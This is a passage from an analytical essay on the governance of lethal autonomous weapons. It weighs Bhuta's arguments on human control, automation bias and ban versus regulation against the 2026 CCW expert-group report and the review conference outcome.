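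Heller also argues that mercy is rare, citing figures from Vietnam suggesting that about 90% of soldiers shoot at the enemy in combat. The figures don't really show this, because a soldier who fires in one battle may hold back in another. His better point is that humans are also free to murder civilians, while engineers might be able to program a weapon never to attack anyone it identifies as a civilian. They could program some mercy too, such as sparing retreating troops, but they would have to think of each case beforehand, so Shany and Shereshevsky's argument is strongest for the cases nobody thought of.

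### Does a person in the loop improve compliance?

Bhuta also told Fleming that operators might lack training in when to ignore a system's recommendations, and that automation bias might make them unwilling to question an advanced machine.

The research Heller cites supports this concern. Automation bias affects experts as well as novices, and teams as well as individuals. Warning operators to check the machine's decisions does not prevent it, and people question a machine less the more reliable it is. People also often make mistakes when they suddenly have to concentrate hard after a long period of monitoring.

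Operators can also trust a machine too little. In 1988 the crew of the American warship USS *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner after ignoring information from their own combat system that the plane was climbing, not descending.

In area B, the recogniser from the earlier illustration correctly flags 19 military objects and wrongly flags 49 civilian ones. The army could meet a requirement that a person approve each attack and still get very different results depending on the operator. An attentive operator who rejects nine in ten of the wrong flags would let through about 5 attacks on civilian objects. An operator who has come to trust the machine and rejects only one in ten would let through about 44.

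A rule that only requires a person in the loop therefore guarantees very little. But even the second operator prevents about five wrongful attacks, so the rule's weakness is not a reason for armies to remove the person. Heller's case for removing the operator depends on his prediction that autonomous weapons will eventually comply with IHL better than soldiers do. Until someone shows this for a particular weapon and setting, a weak check is better than none, provided that commanders do not use it to justify sending the weapon somewhere more dangerous.

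Better design could make the check stronger. Automation bias is worse when an operator can only veto what the machine has decided, which is a reason to have people choose among targets instead. GC REAIM describes systems that show operators evidence against the system's own recommendations, or that leave hard moral choices to a person. Holland Michel suggests making users confirm from another source that no civilians are near before they can approve an attack. The Commission also recommends training to reduce automation bias, but the research Heller cites gives less reason for optimism about training. All these checks take time, which the crew of a ship under missile attack may not have.

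### Where Bhuta's statements fit

Bhuta has not addressed the question directly, but his statements fit best with the view that existing law determines how much human control an attack needs, and that it may sometimes permit an autonomous attack. He thinks the substance of the rules on hostilities does not need replacing, and he treats weapons that can decide to kill as something for states to regulate. Lieblich and Benvenisti, by contrast, consider such weapons already unlawful.

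Like Heller, Bhuta attaches great importance to what people do before an attack. But he asks for human judgement as well as lawfulness, and he raises automation bias as a reason to regulate these weapons, not to remove the operator.

A treaty duty of human control could be compatible with Bhuta's position. He wants states to commit to making the existing rules effective, and they might do so partly by promising to keep a trained and attentive person in charge of attacks in populated areas. His statements give less support to the duty that Shany and Shereshevsky propose, which would apply even to a weapon that complied with every rule of IHL. He has called human rights norms indispensable for governing military AI, but his recorded statements don't use them to argue for such a duty.

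## Whether to ban or regulate autonomous weapons

In the *Nature* interview of October 2025, Bhuta told Fleming that a ban on autonomous weapons "might seem attractive" but would be ineffective. He said that international law relies on the consent of sovereign states, some of which might refuse, and that even if they all accepted the ban, changes in the technology might quickly make it ineffective.

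He did not elaborate on the point about technology, but negotiators could describe the weapons they know about, and engineers could then build something that does the same job but falls outside the description. An army could also comply by buying remotely piloted drones, then make them autonomous later with a software update.

Bhuta wants countries to converge on regulatory structures that they regard as effective ways of complying with international law, rather than on a ban. He thought this was achievable even though he considered the current US administration short-term and transactional. He said that 190 to 200 countries still had an appetite for global governance, though he presumably meant the figure loosely, since that is nearly every state in the world. He noted that China, in its official statements, urges a human-centred approach that pays attention to reliability and unnecessary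 risk, and he saw the same approach in Britain, Australia and many western European states, including France and Germany. He expected states to recognise a common interest in regulation and thought they could agree on an international framework, but he did not say when or whether it would be binding. He feared that without a framework there would be an arms race in which countries leave out safeguards for fear of falling behind.

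### The case for prohibition

Human Rights Watch campaigns for a binding treaty, and its *Statement to CCW GGE Consultation on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2026) calls for an explicit prohibition on systems that inherently lack meaningful human control. The organisation objected that the draft then under discussion told states to maintain control but did not make clear that a weapon without it should be illegal.

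Its senior arms adviser, Bonnie Docherty, worked on the treaties banning cluster munitions and nuclear weapons. According to Bot Mutiny, she told the Guardian that states can negotiate a treaty within 15 months. The cluster munitions treaty took about that long, from February 2007 to May 2008. Norway launched those negotiations after a CCW review conference failed to agree on a mandate for them. Canada had done much the same for anti-personnel landmines in 1996, after a CCW review conference produced only modest restrictions. Governments signed a landmine ban the following year.

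The United States, Russia and China joined neither treaty. Supporters of a ban answer the consent argument by saying that such treaties can still change behavior in countries that have not joined, because they make a weapon disreputable. In 2014 the United States announced that it would stop using anti-personnel mines outside the Korean peninsula. Two years later Textron, the last American manufacturer of cluster munitions, said it would stop making them. It is hard to prove that the treaties caused either decision, but they probably helped.

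The effect has not lasted well in wartime. The United States later relaxed its policy on mines, and it has sent both kinds of weapon to Ukraine, where Russia has also used both. In 2025 Estonia, Finland, Latvia, Lithuania and Poland, which all border Russia, gave notice that they were leaving the landmine treaty. This suggests that stigma works best on weapons that armies think they can do without, and many armies now consider autonomy essential. A ban on autonomous weapons would also be harder to verify, because inspectors can count landmines but a drone's autonomy may exist only in its code.

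Still, more than 160 states joined the landmine treaty, and most have kept their promise. Bhuta's consent argument shows that a ban on autonomous weapons would be incomplete. To show that it would be ineffective, he would also need to argue that restraint by the states that joined would achieve little without the others. That may be true, since a few military powers lead the development of these weapons, but he did not make that argument in the interview.

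### Why the United States and Russia think existing law is enough

When the expert group met in March 2026, Russia and the United States were among the states opposing a new binding instrument, arguing that existing law suffices. Russia explained its position more fully that September, at a meeting to prepare for the CCW's review conference. According to the UN's *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, an automatic transcript, the Russian delegate said that IHL applies fully to weapons that use AI and that there was no convincing argument for further restrictions or prohibitions. The delegate argued that autonomy could have humanitarian benefits, and said that human control was important for complying with IHL but that each state should choose its own methods.

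Bhuta also sees no need for new rules on the conduct of hostilities. Russia would let each state decide how to keep its weapons within the law, but Bhuta wants states to make commitments to one another about how they will do so.

The American position in September was closer to Bhuta's. The US delegate wanted further work on how existing rules apply and what specific measures states should take to comply with them, and suggested a mandate of several years, with legal and technical subgroups. Bhuta could accept much of that agenda. But the United States wanted states to share their practices voluntarily, while Bhuta has asked for a commitment and has said a formal treaty could help determine responsibility.

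### Prohibiting some weapons and regulating the rest

Many governments now favour a two-tier approach, under which states would prohibit some autonomous weapons and regulate the others. The Dutch chair of the expert group, Robert in den Bosch, used this structure in his rolling text. The GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), dated 18 December, shows how it would work. (The initials stand for the Group of Governmental Experts and for lethal autonomous weapons systems.)

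The prohibited tier covers weapons that are inherently indiscriminate, cause unnecessary suffering or are otherwise incapable of being used in compliance with IHL. It also covers the use of a weapon when nobody can anticipate and limit its effects as IHL requires. For all other autonomous weapons, the draft lists measures that states "should" take to ensure "context-appropriate human judgement and control":

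- limit the types of target, the duration, the area and the number of attacks;
- prevent the system from significantly changing its own mission without human intervention;
- make sure that someone can deactivate it in time, or that it can disable itself;
- confine it to a defined perimeter and to military objects.

IHL already forbids the use of nearly everything in the prohibited tier, so a government that thinks existing law is sufficient could accept these prohibitions without giving up much. The main new obligation would be not to make, stockpile or transfer such weapons, except in small numbers for training and for developing countermeasures.

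Others want to put more weapons in the prohibited tier. In a working paper for the group's final session, the ICRC (2026) proposed banning autonomous weapons designed or used to target people directly. It would let other autonomous weapons attack only objects that are military by nature, such as radars and tanks. They could not attack a school that soldiers had occupied, even though IHL may allow such an attack. These proposals, like the prohibition Human Rights Watch wants, would outlaw some attacks that could comply with IHL.

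A treaty could include both a ban and regulation. The harder question is whether it should prohibit anything that IHL now permits.

One of Bhuta's remarks seems to conflict with his opposition to a ban. According to Edinburgh Law School's account of his ABC interview in May 2025, he said that UN solutions might include "establishing clear definitions for prohibited AI-assisted weapons", along with frameworks for using AI lawfully and responsibly. Five months later he told Fleming that a ban would not work.

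The earlier remark is the law school's paraphrase, and Bhuta may only have been describing what the UN could do. If he did favour the idea, the two statements are compatible as long as he opposes a ban on all autonomous weapons but accepts one on particular kinds. His recorded statements don't show whether he was describing the idea or supporting it.

His objections to a ban would also apply to some partial bans. A state can refuse to join one, and a list of forbidden designs would soon be out of date. But a prohibition on using weapons whose effects nobody can anticipate would cover new designs too, so the objection about changing technology has much less force against it.

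### The same objections to regulation

Regulation by treaty needs states' consent, just as a ban does. If Russia can refuse to give up a weapon, it can also refuse to limit how long the weapon flies or to show others how it tests the weapon. The consent argument favours regulation only if states that would reject a ban would accept regulation.

Some governments would probably accept regulation because it lets them keep the weapon. They might also converge without a treaty, by copying one another's test procedures and rules of engagement. At the September meeting, India supported using the group to exchange national practices, and warned against stigmatising new technology or impeding legitimate research. Such an exchange is close to the convergence Bhuta described, but it is voluntary, so a government could drop a safeguard as soon as it became inconvenient.

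The technology argument raises a similar problem, since regulators have to define what they are regulating. After years of trying, the expert group agreed on a description in September 2026. Aurel Sari examines the wording in *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (EJIL: Talk!, 2026). The group described a combination of weapons and technological components "operating together" that can identify, select and engage a target, causing loss of life, without intervention by a human operator. Earlier drafts had used the phrase "functionally integrated" to describe the components.

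Sari argues that the change may be significant. Under the older wording, a military weather station that sends data to a missile battery was not part of the weapon, because the battery can fire without it. The new wording is looser, and in a network of sensors, computers and launchers, a different sensor may find the target each time, so it may not be possible to say in advance which combination makes up the autonomous weapon. The chair thought the two versions meant the same thing.

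On Sari's reading, equipment that is not itself a weapon might need a weapons review because it could feed data into an autonomous attack. The review would be a nuisance, but a ban with the same wording could make ordinary military equipment illegal. Negotiators would therefore have a strong incentive to define the weapons narrowly, which would leave more loopholes. This is a better reason to prefer regulation than the speed of technological change alone.

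### What states agreed in September 2026

Bhuta's forecast could soon be checked, because the expert group had to finish its work within a year of the interview. *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (Automated Decision Research, 2026) describes the group's task as formulating "a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature". In September 2025, 42 countries said the rolling text was a sufficient basis for negotiations. The group discussed the text again from 2 to 6 March 2026, in what Varella calls the final stretch (*CCW Report, Vol. 14, No. 2*, 2026), and adopted its report by consensus on 4 September.

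Both Russia and the United States joined that consensus, which supports Bhuta's expectation that states with very different views could find common ground. The report describes the weapons and sets out prohibitions, measures to reduce risk and provisions on responsibility. It also affirms that complying with the law requires control and human judgement.

That last phrase replaced the December draft's "context-appropriate human judgement and control". According to the UN's transcript of the session, the Greek delegate preferred the original but accepted the new wording because the text made clear that humans exercise the control. Italy's delegate later said that humans may exercise it "directly or indirectly". If so, the phrase could cover both an operator who approves each target and a commander who sets limits before launch. States have still not agreed on when the commander's limits are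 enough.

Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots Ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) reports that reaching consensus meant accepting changes that weakened widely supported provisions, at the insistence of Russia, the United States and others. The final version does not mention design and development, ethical considerations, or whether a system is predictable, reliable, explainable and traceable. It covers only international humanitarian law, whereas earlier drafts covered all international law.

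Two of these cuts directly affect Bhuta's concerns. He wants states to make commitments about how they create such weapons as well as how they use them, and the references to design and development were the obvious place for that. He also worries about intrusive data collection, which mainly falls under human rights law. France regretted other gaps, including legal reviews of modified systems, technical standards for testing, and limits on a system's ability to change its own mission. The United States agreed that the group needed more time to work out when and how states should review modifications.

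States had agreed on general principles more easily than on the procedures that would make them effective. By then, according to Human Rights Watch, 76 states supported moving to negotiations, including a majority of the CCW's parties (70 of 128).

### The review conference of November 2026

Before the conference, Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama wanted 25 days of negotiations and a draft protocol in 2027. Løvold (2026) reports in *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes* that Ambassador Elmer Schialer of Peru had also suggested a timetable, with 15 days of negotiations in each of 2027 and 2028 and a draft protocol by the end. On 29 October, 163 countries voted for a UN resolution on autonomous weapons, which fits Bhuta's claim that there is still an appetite for global governance.

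A clear majority at first backed a binding protocol by 2028. In *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, Løvold (2026) traces the concessions the majority then made to try to win over Moscow and Washington. Løvold writes for a group that advocates a treaty, but the sequence of drafts is informative whatever one's view of the result.

| Stage | What the proposed mandate was for |
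|---|---|
| Early in the week | Negotiating a binding protocol by 2028 |
| Friday afternoon | Negotiating a "framework protocol", mainly to specify and codify existing IHL |
| Friday night | An instrument with binding and non-binding elements |
| About 2:00 on Saturday | Negotiating an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions, with its legal force undecided |
| Final text, 21 November | Elaborating an instrument by consensus |

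Russia reportedly objected to the words "negotiate" and "prohibitions and restrictions", and both were gone from the text by 3:30 in the morning. According to Bot Mutiny's summary, diplomats told the Guardian that Russia had been filibustering while the American delegates looked for a consensus. The United States had suggested taking five years. CNA's *States agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028* (2026) names Israel as another opponent whose objections weakened the agreement.

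The outcome gives states until 2028 to work out a possible accord, as the Associated Press reported in ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026). Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called it a "significant achievement" but conceded that people might view it positively or negatively. The Swiss foreign ministry, in a release that Ziegler reproduces, welcomed a mandate to begin drafting an instrument. Stop Killer Robots, a coalition of campaign groups, called the mandate watered down.

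The Swiss view has some merit, because the new mandate is to work out an instrument, whereas the previous one was only to formulate elements of one. But one state could still block the result in 2028, or insist that it have no legal force.

So far, events have matched Bhuta's forecast more closely on principles than on commitments. He never predicted a binding treaty, and a non-binding framework in 2028 could fit what he told *Nature*. It would meet his call for a commitment only if states then kept their promises. He criticised only the American government by name, but Russia proved the greater obstacle in November.

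The countries Bhuta found encouraging agreed more on caution than on whether new rules should be legally binding. According to the Guardian, China was among the states that supported a new protocol or were willing to consider one. Britain, France and Germany, all on Bhuta's list, resisted a binding new law and preferred a non-binding agreement. The newspaper also described European and NATO states as generally open to a protocol, so the three countries' positions may have been more conditional than either description suggests. In September, France had said it could accept a mandate to negotiate but was ready to compromise.

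Løvold concludes that states serious about protecting people from these weapons will have to work outside the CCW, as Canada and Norway did. South Africa wanted a clear negotiating mandate but warned in September against moving the talks elsewhere, because competing processes could deepen the divisions. If the seven countries behind the one-year plan took the talks elsewhere, they could write a stricter treaty that no single state could block. Russia and the United States would probably not join, so the seven would have to show that the treaty could still influence those two states.
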